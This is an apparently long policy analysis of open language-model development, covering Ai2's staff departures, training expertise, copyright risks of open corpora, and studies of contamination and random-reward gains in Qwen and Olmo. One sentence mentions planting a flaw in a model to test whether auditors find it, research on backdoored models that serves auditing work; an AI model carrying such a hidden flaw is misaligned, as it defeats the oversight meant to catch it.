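Published code, data and settings make the next run cheaper, but someone still has to carry it out. Ai2 had an experienced team when it released Olmo 3 in November 2025. Within six months, many of the team's leaders had moved to Microsoft, although Ai2 had recently secured $152 million to build open models.

### The award and the departures

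In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the chip maker Nvidia jointly awarded about $152 million to Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), according to Ai2's December newsletter (Ai2, 2025). Noah Smith of Ai2 leads the project, and four universities take part. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) puts Nvidia's share at $77 million, which leaves about $75 million from the NSF. The award averages roughly $30 million a year over five years. That is close to the low estimate of Olmo 3's full cost, so the award could sustain work at about that scale. The project's stated aim is to support scientific research with open models, and AI safety is at most a side benefit.

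On 12 March 2026 Ai2 announced that its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leaving after two and a half years. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that he and the board chair, Bill Hilf, had been discussing the change for about six months, so the talks must have begun within weeks of the OMAI award. Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive. The chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, also left.

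Later that month GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi, Lebrecht and two of Ai2's research leaders, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna. Hajishirzi had co-led Olmo and was one of OMAI's principal investigators. Krishna had led work on Molmo, Ai2's models for images and video. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their professorships at the University of Washington.

By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 staff and researchers at Microsoft, including what it called the core of the Olmo effort. The six newly named were Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. Groeneveld was the first author of the paper on the original OLMo models. A Microsoft spokesperson said the group had joined the company's Superintelligence team, which builds its own large models, and that its work included post-training. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026)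 reports that Farhadi was leading that team by August.

Ai2 spoke of "a small number of departures". That is accurate for the institute as a whole, where ten people are about 5% of a staff of roughly 200, but misleading for Olmo. If all six researchers named in May were among Olmo 3's 30 core contributors, the project lost a fifth of that group as well as one of its leaders.

### Why they left

Hilf attributed Farhadi's departure to the cost of computing. Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, on which companies spend billions of dollars a year. Hilf told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board has to weigh whether trying to keep pace with them is the best use of philanthropic money. He also said that Ai2 would continue with Olmo and that its 2026 programmes were fully funded.

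Unnamed sources with knowledge of the situation gave GeekWire a further reason. Ai2's main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created under the instructions of Ai2's founder, Paul Allen. The sources said the fund was replacing its overall yearly grant to Ai2 with one that required Ai2 to submit proposals. They expected the fund to favour practical uses of AI over open foundation models, the general-purpose models that others adapt. A fund spokesperson replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its broader strategies.

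That reply doesn't address the reported move to proposals or settle the fund's future priorities. Nobody has confirmed on the record that the fund intends to give less to model training, but Hilf's account and the anonymous one both describe doubts about spending philanthropic money on ever larger models. A researcher who expected to compete for each grant against projects in health or conservation would have had a reason to leave, even while the current year's budget was safe.

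One of Ai2's newer applied projects is to turn a weather model into an open tool for climate projections. Bishop reports in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (2026) that Google is giving the institute about $5 million for this, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits. This is weak evidence about the fund's intentions, because the money comes from Google and Ai2 already worked on climate.

### The skills a large run requires

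Pretraining a model of Olmo 3's size takes several kinds of expertise, and a mistake in any of them can waste weeks of computing.

Distributed training means spreading one model's training over many processors. Engineers have to do this because of memory. In a common setup, each parameter needs about 16 bytes during training: two for the weight, two for the gradient (the direction in which the weight should change), and twelve for a more precise copy and the optimizer's records. For a 32B model that gives

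16 × 32 billion bytes = 512 gigabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least seven, not counting memory for intermediate results. To finish training in weeks, the team needs hundreds more, all of which exchange results at every update.

One failure can then stop the whole run. If each GPU failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 1,024 would have a failure about every 43 hours. The engineers need to detect the fault, replace the machine and restart from a recent checkpoint. Even with an experienced team, crashes and similar problems added about $400,000 to the cost of pretraining Olmo 3 32B, at $2 per GPU-hour.

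Work on the data pipeline starts long before the run. The team has to extract text from web pages and documents, remove duplicates and poor material, and decide how much of each source to use. It also has to deliver trillions of tokens to the cluster quickly enough to keep the processors busy. A bug here may not crash the run. The model then trains on the wrong text, and the team may notice only when it sees the benchmark scores.

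Numerical stability is harder to learn from a manual. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital to build an open reasoning model* describes how Arcee AI, an American start-up, found this out while training Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model of about 400 billion parameters. The model has 256 experts and sends each token to four of them, so each expert would receive 4/256, or 1.6%, of the tokens if the load were even. In early runs, some experts stopped receiving tokens and the model stopped improving.

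The cause was the rule for balancing the load. The model adds a bias bᵢ to expert i's score when it chooses where to send a token, and the training program adjusts this bias by a fixed step u:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(target load − actual loadᵢ)

The correction was the same size whether an expert was slightly or severely overloaded, so the loads kept swinging past their targets. Arcee's engineers made the correction depend on the size of the imbalance and smoothed it over time. After that the run finished without a sudden jump in loss. However, they were short of time and introduced five other stabilising measures alongside the new rule, so it's unclear how much the rule contributed.

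The rest of the work depends on evaluation, because the team uses results from small models to choose the settings for the large one. Someone has to know which of those results will hold for the large one. In DataDecide, results from small models identified the better of two corpora about 80% of the time, so even a good method leaves many decisions to judgement.

### Team sizes and pay

The Pythia paper has 13 authors, while Olmo 3's report lists 30 core contributors and 37 others. Apertus draws on staff from two universities and a national supercomputing centre. Author lists measure labour poorly because they count someone who ran the cluster for a year the same as someone who wrote one benchmark.

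Even so, headcount seems to grow much more slowly than computing. Pretraining Olmo 3 32B took about fifty times as many operations as pretraining Pythia-12B, but Olmo 3's author list is only about five times as long. Many of the extra people worked on stages that Pythia didn't have, such as reinforcement learning. Computing will therefore probably take a growing share of the budget as a funder moves from small models to larger ones.

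Salaries are still substantial. Ai2's advertisement *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* offers a postdoc $159,650 a year to adapt language models to brain-cell data. Adding a third for benefits and overheads gives about $213,000, near the bottom of the $200,000 to $400,000 range per person assumed in the estimate for Olmo 3. Senior engineers who can run a large cluster would cost more.

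Companies can also pay through acquisitions. In 2020 Apple bought Xnor.ai, a start-up that Farhadi had co-founded at Ai2, for an estimated $200 million, according to GeekWire. That price covered technology as well as people, so it is a poor guide to individual salaries, but it exceeds the entire OMAI award.

Paying ten leading researchers $1 million a year each to stay at a nonprofit would cost $10 million, a third of OMAI's annual budget. Even that might not have kept them if they were attracted by the chance to train much larger models. Microsoft could offer both high salaries and that chance, while a nonprofit that cut its computing budget to raise salaries would become less attractive to the same people.

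### Testing whether talent is the bottleneck

The departures are the best evidence that skilled people are scarcer than money. Ai2 had full funding for the year and a large award for the next several years, but it still lost much of the leadership of its main project. Another $10 million donation for GPUs in March would probably not have prevented the departures.

Hilf attributed Farhadi's departure to the lack of a much larger budget, which complicates this reading. In his account, talented people go where the computing power is. If he is right, $30 million a year is too little to keep people who want to work at the frontier, but a much larger sum might have kept them.

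Ai2's work since then is the main evidence on the other side. In May, weeks after the first departures, it brought a cluster of Nvidia B300 systems online with the OMAI money. It also announced that Iz Beltagy, the second author of the first OLMo paper, had returned as research lead of the Olmo team. The cluster shows that the funding survived the departures, but not whether the remaining staff know how to use it. The results that Ai2 listed at the time, including Olmo Hybrid and Molmo 2, are also weak evidence of the remaining staff's ability. Ai2 published them no later than eight weeks after the first departures, so most of the work must have been done before anyone left.

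The autumn releases are more informative. On 1 October Ai2 published Olmo-core 3, its rebuilt training software for very large mixture-of-experts models. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) calls it a core system behind the next Olmo. Eight days later Ai2 reported that it was pretraining that model, which combines recurrent layers, attention and a mixture of experts. On 30 November it released the Olmicro suite, the first of four open releases that week.

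Olmicro's predictable scores are good evidence that Ai2 can still pretrain models reliably. But pretraining the largest Olmicro model took only about one-thirteenth as many operations as pretraining Olmo 3 32B, on one-eighth as many GPUs. EMO, a mixture-of-experts model from Ai2 and the University of California, Berkeley, took less than 1% as many operations as Olmo 3 32B, by the formula used earlier. It has 14 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion for each token, and it trained on 1 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance*.

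The other releases from that week focus on different skills. Ai2's *Molmo 3* describes models of 4 and 8 billion parameters that reason about images, video and three-dimensional space. DR Tulu 2 is a 4B model that searches for sources and writes research reports. During training, its developers replaced live web searches with a simulated search engine, which cut search fees in their experiments from $4,548 to $17.52, according to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*. The project involved no new pretraining. The team started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight Chinese model, as Gigazine's *わずか40億パラメーターで100倍規模の大型AIモデルに匹敵する調査能力を備えた「DR Tulu 2」が登場* reports. Anyone studying where DR Tulu 2's habits came from could not trace them into Qwen's training data, which is undisclosed.

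Arcee's example also counts against the idea that talent is a strict bottleneck. Arcee, a start-up far smaller than Microsoft, trained its 400B base model in 33 days on 2,048 B300s for about $20 million, half of all the venture capital it had raised. It ran into serious problems and solved them. People able to train large models evidently work outside the biggest companies, though Arcee had to stake much of its future on a single model.

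So Ai2 can replace enough expertise to keep producing small fully open models, and probably to train larger ones. The next Olmo will be a much better test. If it performs well and Ai2 releases it with its data and checkpoints, $30 million a year will appear to have been enough to recover from the departures. A long delay or a weak model would be harder to interpret, since the new architecture could be the cause as easily as the loss of staff.

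### Whether published code and coding agents reduce the number of people needed

Published code helps others repeat a training run. Google recently recreated the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B, as Ai2 noted in October, after adapting Ai2's recipe to Google's own training software and processors. This suggests that Ai2's release contains most of what a competent team needs. But Google has plenty of skilled engineers, so it doesn't show that three people at a university could do the same.

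Microsoft could already download Olmo 3's data, software and settings for free, but it still hired the people who made them. Presumably it wanted their judgement about what to try next, which a repository only partly records. That judgement matters less for most safety experiments, because a team that removes one class of documents and reruns a known recipe has few new design decisions to make.

AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, should save the most labour where someone can check their work quickly. For example, a person can run a data filter or a benchmark script on a sample and look at the output. Agents would probably have helped less with Arcee's collapsing experts, because the engineers had to test each possible fix in a training run, and writing code faster doesn't shorten the run. Development already used most of the computing for Olmo 3, so agents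 that proposed more experiments could increase the computing bill.

Any estimate of how many jobs this saves is still a guess. Readers can check it roughly when the next Olmo report comes out, by comparing its number of core contributors with the 30 listed for Olmo 3. A shorter list for a larger model would suggest that better tools had replaced some of the labour, although it might also mean that Ai2 had struggled to hire.

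## The Pile and the Common Pile: copyright in open training data

Developers of fully open models have to publish their training text, and other people usually own the copyright in most of it. All developers copy text to train on it, but fully open developers also distribute those copies. Copyright law treats copying and distribution as separate rights, so a court could excuse the training and still find that publishing the corpus was illegal.

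Publishing a corpus also gives rights-holders evidence, because they can search it for their own titles. Authors who suspect that a company trained a closed model on their books usually need a court order to see its records. Developers therefore have a legal reason to keep their data private, even though researchers would find it useful.

### The Pile and Books3

EleutherAI released the Pile at the end of 2020. It contained 825 gibibytes of mostly English text from 22 sources. One source, Books3, contained the full text of about 197,000 books, which the independent developer Shawn Presser had taken from a site for pirated e-books. He wanted people outside large companies to be able to train on books too. Books3 made up about 12% of the Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models.

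In February 2023, Meta's paper on its first Llama model listed Books3 as a source of training data. That July, a group of authors sued Meta and cited the paper in their complaint. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published later the same month, did not list that model's sources. The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the change, but the case had shown that disclosing sources could create legal risk.

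In August 2023 The Eye, the website that hosted the Pile, removed Books3 after a complaint from Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. In October another group of authors sued Meta, Microsoft, Bloomberg and EleutherAI over Books3, though they later dropped EleutherAI from the case. Anthropic had also used Books3, which The Space Lab's *Anthropic, Claude, Authors and Publishers* (2026) lists among the sources of the pirated library that later cost the company $1.5 billion.

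The removal also made the Pile less useful for research. Researchers repeating a Pythia experiment must either leave out Books3, and so train on different text from the original, or use a complete copy and take on the legal risk.

### What US courts have decided

US law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. They view a use more favorably if it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose.

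In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a language model on books was fair use. He called it "quintessentially transformative", according to Mondaq's *Out Of The Shadow Library* (2026). But he did not excuse Anthropic for downloading more than seven million pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library. The Straits Times' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.9 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* reports that Anthropic faced a trial over those copies, with potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026).

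The settlement therefore depended on how Anthropic got and kept the books. It sets no precedent, and some authors and publishers who opted out are still suing.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in the Llama case because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence that Meta's copying harmed the market for their books. He added that copying protected works without permission to train models will often be illegal. His ruling left open the authors' separate claim that Meta had distributed their books to other users while downloading them through a file-sharing network. For open corpora, that claim may matter more than the ruling on training.

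The Third Circuit, the first federal appeals court to consider fair use in AI training, held on 29 September 2026 that ROSS Intelligence's training of a legal search engine was not fair use. ROSS had built the tool to compete with Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters, and trained it on about 25,000 memos based on Westlaw's summaries of points of law. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* stresses that the tool returned passages from court opinions and generated no new text, so the decision doesn't settle the question for language models.

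The Third Circuit also counted harm to a developing market for licensing text as training data. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) describes this as hard to reconcile with the rulings of Alsup and Chhabria, who both refused to count lost licence fees. The law firm suggests that the decisions may be compatible if lost fees matter only when the use isn't transformative.

ROSS could have used the court opinions themselves, which are free. The court observed that "ease is not a justification for copying", according to The National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*. Rights-holders may similarly argue that model developers could use the large collections of openly licensed text that now exist. That argument would be weaker against model developers than against ROSS, because the court had already found ROSS's use barely transformative.

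No ruling has yet settled the matter for generative models. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), a summary by an automated newsroom, reports that OpenAI asked a New York court in September to declare its pretraining on news articles fair use, and that the court had not ruled by 5 November. It also reports the US Copyright Office's view that non-commercial research is likely to be fair use if the model's outputs don't reproduce the works. That view favours nonprofits that train models, but it doesn't cover distributing the training text. The victories of Anthropic and Meta don't show that a public corpus would be lawful, because both companies kept their corpora private. A downloadable corpus contains the full text of a novel, whereas a model trained on that novel is very different from it.

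### The research exception and the AI Act in Europe

European copyright law has exceptions for text and data mining, which means analysing large amounts of material by computer. One covers non-commercial scientific research, and rights-holders can't opt out of it. A broader exception covers everyone else unless the rights-holder has opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable.

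German courts applied these rules to LAION, a nonprofit that published a dataset of almost six billion image links with descriptions. LAION had downloaded the images to check that the descriptions matched, and a photographer sued over one of his. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled that the research exception covered the download, even though companies also used the dataset. The city's higher regional court rejected the photographer's appeal in December 2025. It held that the broader exception also applied, because the hosting site's ban on automated downloading was not machine-readable. It allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

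These decisions give nonprofits only limited protection. LAION published links to pictures and descriptions of them, but not the pictures themselves. The German research exception allows a team to share its copies with a defined group of collaborators and with people checking the quality of the research, but not with the public.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers who release general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including honoring machine-readable opt-outs, and to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. The summary follows an official template and lists the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties but not from these two. The Act excludes models developed solely for scientific research, but a project that lets anyone use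 its model for any purpose can't safely rely on that exclusion. A fully open project already has the information for the summary, so honoring opt-outs is the more demanding duty.

### The Common Pile: how much openly licensed text exists

EleutherAI and researchers at a dozen or so other institutions have since built a corpus that should avoid most of these problems. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes a collection limited to works in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. This allows Creative Commons licences that require only attribution, or that also require adaptations to carry the same licence, but rules out any licence that forbids commercial use or adaptations. The team also left out text written by language models, because it is unclear whether a developer can freely license the output of a model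 trained on unlicensed text.

The harder task was to establish whether a licence was genuine. People often upload other people's work with a false licence, which Kandpal and colleagues call "license laundering". The licence on a web corpus also doesn't cover the documents inside it. They rejected several well-known sources for such reasons. For web pages, they searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for Creative Commons markers, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept 537. Some mislabelled text probably remains in the dataset.

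The Common Pile contains 7.6 terabytes from 30 sources, including scientific papers, government documents, old books, patents and code. Almost two-thirds was code, most of which the team discarded as low-quality. Filtering and removing duplicates left 1.8 terabytes. That is roughly 460 billion tokens, or one-thirteenth of Olmo 3's pretraining text, at the team's ratio of about four bytes per token.

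The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on one and two trillion tokens. To reach one trillion, it had to use the best sources about six times, though it used only a quarter of the patents. Judging by the published sizes, this mixture contains about 315 billion distinct tokens. For the two-trillion-token run, the team went through the mixture twice, so it used some sources up to 16 times. The table compares Comma with models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens of unlicensed text, and therefore with about the same computation.

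| Model | Tokens | Average of 11 tests | Average without the two coding tests | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 1T | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 | 62.6 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 | 76.2 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 59.7 | 77.6 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 59.8 | 72.6 |
| Comma 2T | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 | 74.1 |

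Comma 1T has the highest average score of the models trained on one trillion tokens, but without the coding tests it trails the others by about a point. It is good at exam questions and poor at HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can predict how an everyday scene continues. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the corpus contains too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport.

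The other models in the table date from 2023 and early 2024, and developers have since become better at selecting web text. A smaller experiment gives a more current comparison. The team trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on the Common Pile mixture averaged 40.8 points, compared with 39.6 for the original Pile, 37.6 for the best earlier openly licensed corpus, and 43.7 for FineWeb, a carefully filtered web corpus. So restricting the data to licensed text lowered the average score by about three points, mostly because of lower scores on tests of everyday common sense. The team doesn't report repeated seeds for this comparison, but the eight-point gap on HellaSwag, one of those tests, is unlikely to be chance.

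The bigger limitation is quantity. Qwen3 8B, which trained on 36 trillion tokens, averages 71.3 on the tests in the table. Most of its advantage probably comes from the much longer training, but matching that length with licensed text would take almost 80 passes through the whole Common Pile. The supply is growing, since about half of the collection dates from 2020 or later.

The Mozilla Foundation and the venture capital firm Sutter Hill Ventures funded the project, with further support from Canadian and US public research bodies. Repeating the shorter Comma run would take about 29,000 H100-hours at the speed Ai2 achieved with Olmo 3. At $2 an hour, that would cost just under $60,000, with no allowance for failures.

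### Apertus: opt-outs instead of licences

The Swiss Apertus models use far more text because their developers assume they may use a web page unless its owner objects. According to *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first version, the team ranked websites by how much text they contribute and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages. It then downloaded each site's robots.txt file, where owners list what crawlers should avoid. If a site blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, the team deleted its pages from every crawl since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages, and left enough for a training run of 15 trillion tokens.

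However, an owner who hasn't opted out hasn't granted a licence, and the corpus still contains many copyrighted pages whose owners never edited a robots.txt file. The amount of data left can depend heavily on whether silence is treated as permission or refusal. For one collection of web pages with images, Xu and colleagues calculated that excluding sites known to have opted out would remove about 2%, while keeping only sites in their permissions database would remove about 96%.

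*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) tested how excluding websites that opt out affects a model's performance. One model of 1.5 billion parameters was trained on 100 billion tokens of an educational web corpus, and another on the same corpus without the sites that had opted out. The unfiltered model averaged 42.5 on ten general tests and the filtered model 42.8. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well gave 42.6. The filtered model's slight lead comes entirely from one test on which the other model was close to guessing, so the averages are best read as showing no measurable difference. The filtered model did worse on facts from tables and lists and on deliberately falsified claims. In a separate experiment, adding back medical sites that had opted out improved medical knowledge. The study comes from the two universities behind Apertus, so an independent replication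 would be useful.

The loss is small partly because other sites republish the same text. After filtering, the share of documents containing a 50-word fragment that matches the *New York Times* website fell only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Honoring opt-outs therefore respects site owners' wishes, but it is a less reliable way to remove their text.

Apertus also trains its models in a way that makes them less likely to reproduce training text verbatim. The training loss leaves out about 2% of tokens. Whether a token is left out depends on the 50 tokens before it, so the same tokens are left out each time a passage repeats. The model is never directly trained to predict those tokens in that passage, so it tends to make mistakes when reproducing it. This makes Apertus less typical as a subject for research on memorisation. To keep some of that research possible, the team added passages from out-of-copyright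 books to the data, repeating them between 1 and 128 times.

For version 1.5, Xu and colleagues published their data preparation code and a list of every training dataset with its version and licence. All the datasets can be downloaded. Xu and colleagues excluded material licensed only for research or non-commercial use, and material under share-alike licences, which the Common Pile accepts.

### What a funder could pay for

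A grant that allows only openly licensed text carries the least legal risk, but at small scale the resulting models score a few points lower on benchmarks. Such text suits experiments that repeat pretraining with one change. DataDecide's 1B models, for example, each trained on 100 billion tokens, less than a third of the distinct text in Comma's mixture. Anyone could download the exact corpus, search it, alter it and publish the altered version. However, the corpus differs from what companies train on. It has almost no recent commercial fiction and relatively little casual writing, so it would be a poor choice for studying how stories about AI or the tone of online forums shape a model. At Olmo 3's scale, repeating the text would also become a serious problem.

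A developer can publish a recipe in place of the corpus without reducing model quality. The developer releases links, filters and a fingerprint of each document, and other teams collect the text themselves. LAION did this with images. The developer avoids distributing the works, though each team still makes its own copies. But sources disappear. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, stopped publishing full copies of its content to a public archive in July 2024, and its new export tool leaves out many questions that the old copies included. Kandpal and colleagues had to combine older files with ones uploaded by volunteers. After a few such losses, another team can still train a similar model but can't reconstruct the exact batches, which experiments like Pythia's study of memorisation depend on.

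A nonprofit could also keep the corpus on its own servers and let researchers search it. US precedent is favourable. In the HathiTrust (2014) and Google Books (2015) cases, an appeals court held that scanning whole books to make them searchable was fair use. Researchers could trace an answer to similar passages, count how often a fact appears or check whether test questions leaked into the training data. Ai2 lists models' reuse of human-written text among the problems outsiders have found with its open releases, and studying that reuse mainly requires search. Researchers could not repeat the training with a class of documents removed unless the host ran it for them, which would require GPUs, staff and a fair way to choose between requests.

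An indemnity, a promise to pay a grantee's legal costs and damages, leaves the model and the data unchanged. Its cost is hard to limit. At $3,000 a book, a claim covering a tenth of Books3 would come to about $59 million, more than the high estimate for the total cost of Olmo 3. An indemnity also cannot keep a corpus online, because the hosting company can still delete the files, as The Eye did. It makes more sense if it is capped at a few million dollars and covers a project that respects opt-outs and uses no pirated sources.

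A funder could also combine these options. For runs of up to about a trillion tokens, it could require licensed text and full publication of the corpus, and accept the small loss in quality. Larger runs need web text. For these, a recipe with retroactive opt-outs would keep the model competitive, and a search service would preserve much of the research value. Neither would let outsiders repeat the run exactly, so a funder who wants that would also have to pay for secure access to the original text.

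## Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek: what free weights already allow

A new open training run has to compete with strong models that anyone can download for free, including Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the DeepSeek models. Much current safety research needs only their final weights.

### What researchers can do with final weights

Final weights are enough for most interpretability research, which studies how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. They are also enough for steering, studying emergent misalignment, and planting a flaw in a model to see whether auditors can find it. Baines and colleagues' charter experiment started from final weights.

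Two studies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, show how much researchers can learn without the training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the model had memorised MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2% correctly. A model can rarely guess the exact ending of a problem it has never seen, so this is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training text.

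The other study, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026), examined how training on faulty rewards can improve a model's answers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, June 2025) had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from reinforcement learning with random rewards. Yan, Li and colleagues transferred internal activations from a copy trained on such faulty rewards to the original model, layer by layer, and checked whether the original then answered correctly. The effect stayed strong through layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They concluded that these middle layers trigger the recall of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to it. By scaling certain neurons in the middle layers, they could strengthen or weaken the gain. Llama showed no comparable pattern.

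However, Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Reinforcement learning can also correct an answer by teaching the model to finish in the expected format, and the team suspected this explained a small gain on LiveMathBench. Their definition of a leaked question therefore assumes part of what the study set out to show. With access to Qwen's training text, they could have checked which questions it contained.

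### Three explanations for the random-reward result

Reinforcement learning on mathematics commonly uses a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer i a reward rᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The program then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Shao and colleagues replaced the correctness check with a coin toss. A then averages zero for every answer, so the rewards should push the model in no particular direction. Yet Qwen gained 21.4 points, close to the 29.1 it gained with correct rewards. Random rewards often did nothing for Llama 3 and OLMo 2. A researcher who tested a new reward scheme only on Qwen could therefore have credited the scheme with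 a gain that random rewards would also have produced.

Shao and colleagues blamed a safety limit in GRPO. To keep training stable, it stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability beyond a certain ratio:

new probability ≤ (1 + ε) · old probability

If ε is 0.2, a token with a probability of 60% has room to rise to 72%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Over many updates, this clipping could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen had a useful habit of reasoning in computer code that it didn't run, and the share of its answers that did so rose from 65% to more than 90%. If this explanation is right, a model without such a habit would gain little.

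Wu and colleagues instead blamed contamination, meaning that the test questions had leaked into the training data. They generated new arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen and repeated the training on those. Qwen improved steadily only when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse at mathematics.

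They also found that Qwen's official chat format lowered the untrained model's score, so that much of the apparent gain only restored what the model could already do without the format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the group behind the original finding, reports a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 from an irrelevant prompt, with no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several reinforcement learning papers, including that of Shao and colleagues, for weak baselines. They argue that a claimed gain in reasoning should at least exceed what better prompting alone can achieve.

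Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, rejected both main explanations. They calculated an upper bound on the effect of clipping and found it too small for the model to learn anything from. They also saw similar gains in Llama models and in QwQ, so contamination of Qwen-Math could not fully explain the gains. In their account, random rewards do harm when they reinforce wrong answers, which stronger models produce less often. This better explains why a strong model avoids damage than why it improves.

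*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the field, considers the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. It also notes that the original gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after Qwen2.5's release. This result fits the contamination account best.

### Olmo 3 RL-Zero: the experiment with known data

None of these groups could search the text Qwen was trained on. Ai2 built Olmo 3 RL-Zero so that researchers could run such experiments on a model whose training data they can check. Like DeepSeek's R1-Zero, it starts reinforcement learning from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or preference training first.

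For the mathematics version, Ai2 proceeded in three steps:

1. It combined four public sets of problems, thinned out similar questions, and removed those that overlapped with Olmo 3's training text or with the tests.
2. It dropped every problem that the base model already solved in eight out of eight attempts, which left about 13,300.
3. It trained the base model with correct rewards and, as a control, with random ones.

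With correct rewards, the 7B model's scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose quickly over the first few hundred updates and slowly after that. With random rewards, scores on every benchmark stayed flat or fell. Ai2 took this as evidence that it had removed the overlaps.

The random-reward control is weaker evidence of clean data than it looks, because OLMo 2 had also failed to benefit from random rewards. The flat scores might reflect how Olmo models respond to this training rather than how clean the data is. To find out whether the control can detect contamination in Olmo, Ai2 would have to train a copy of the model on data that includes test questions and see whether random rewards then raise its score. The search for overlaps is better evidence because anyone can repeat it on the published text, but it can miss paraphrased questions, which other researchers have found in Olmo 3's data.

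Mao, Yu and colleagues later found, in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), that random rewards can help Olmo after all, depending on when the training takes place. They trained each of 37 public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B for 500 updates on newly generated arithmetic word problems, then tested it on 200 held-out problems.

Early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards raised average accuracy by more than half a point. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised it by 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by 4.3 points. After only 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points from 13.5%. Leaked answers can't easily explain this gain, because the team generated the problems itself. But the effect was erratic. Four of the eight runs at that checkpoint produced most of the gain, and the average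 change across twelve mid-training checkpoints ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8.

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the quality of a model's answers explains its gains. They trained the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same answers with the same random rewards, sixteen times each. When the mid-trained model had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9. Both had seen the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance, so something else about the mid-trained model must have caused the difference.

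Ai2's published data suggests what that might be. The team's test problems were new, but OLMo 2's mid-training text included many school mathematics problems in a similar style, including GSM8K's training questions. Training on similar problems is a milder form of exposure than memorising a test, and outsiders can't measure either form directly in Qwen.

Mao and colleagues report a similar pattern in Olmo 3 7B, with large gains from random rewards appearing later in mid-training. Ai2's control run with random rewards showed no such gains, but this may be because Ai2 tested competition problems, which are much harder. Random rewards may sometimes bring out a skill that a model has nearly acquired without helping it solve problems that are too hard for it.

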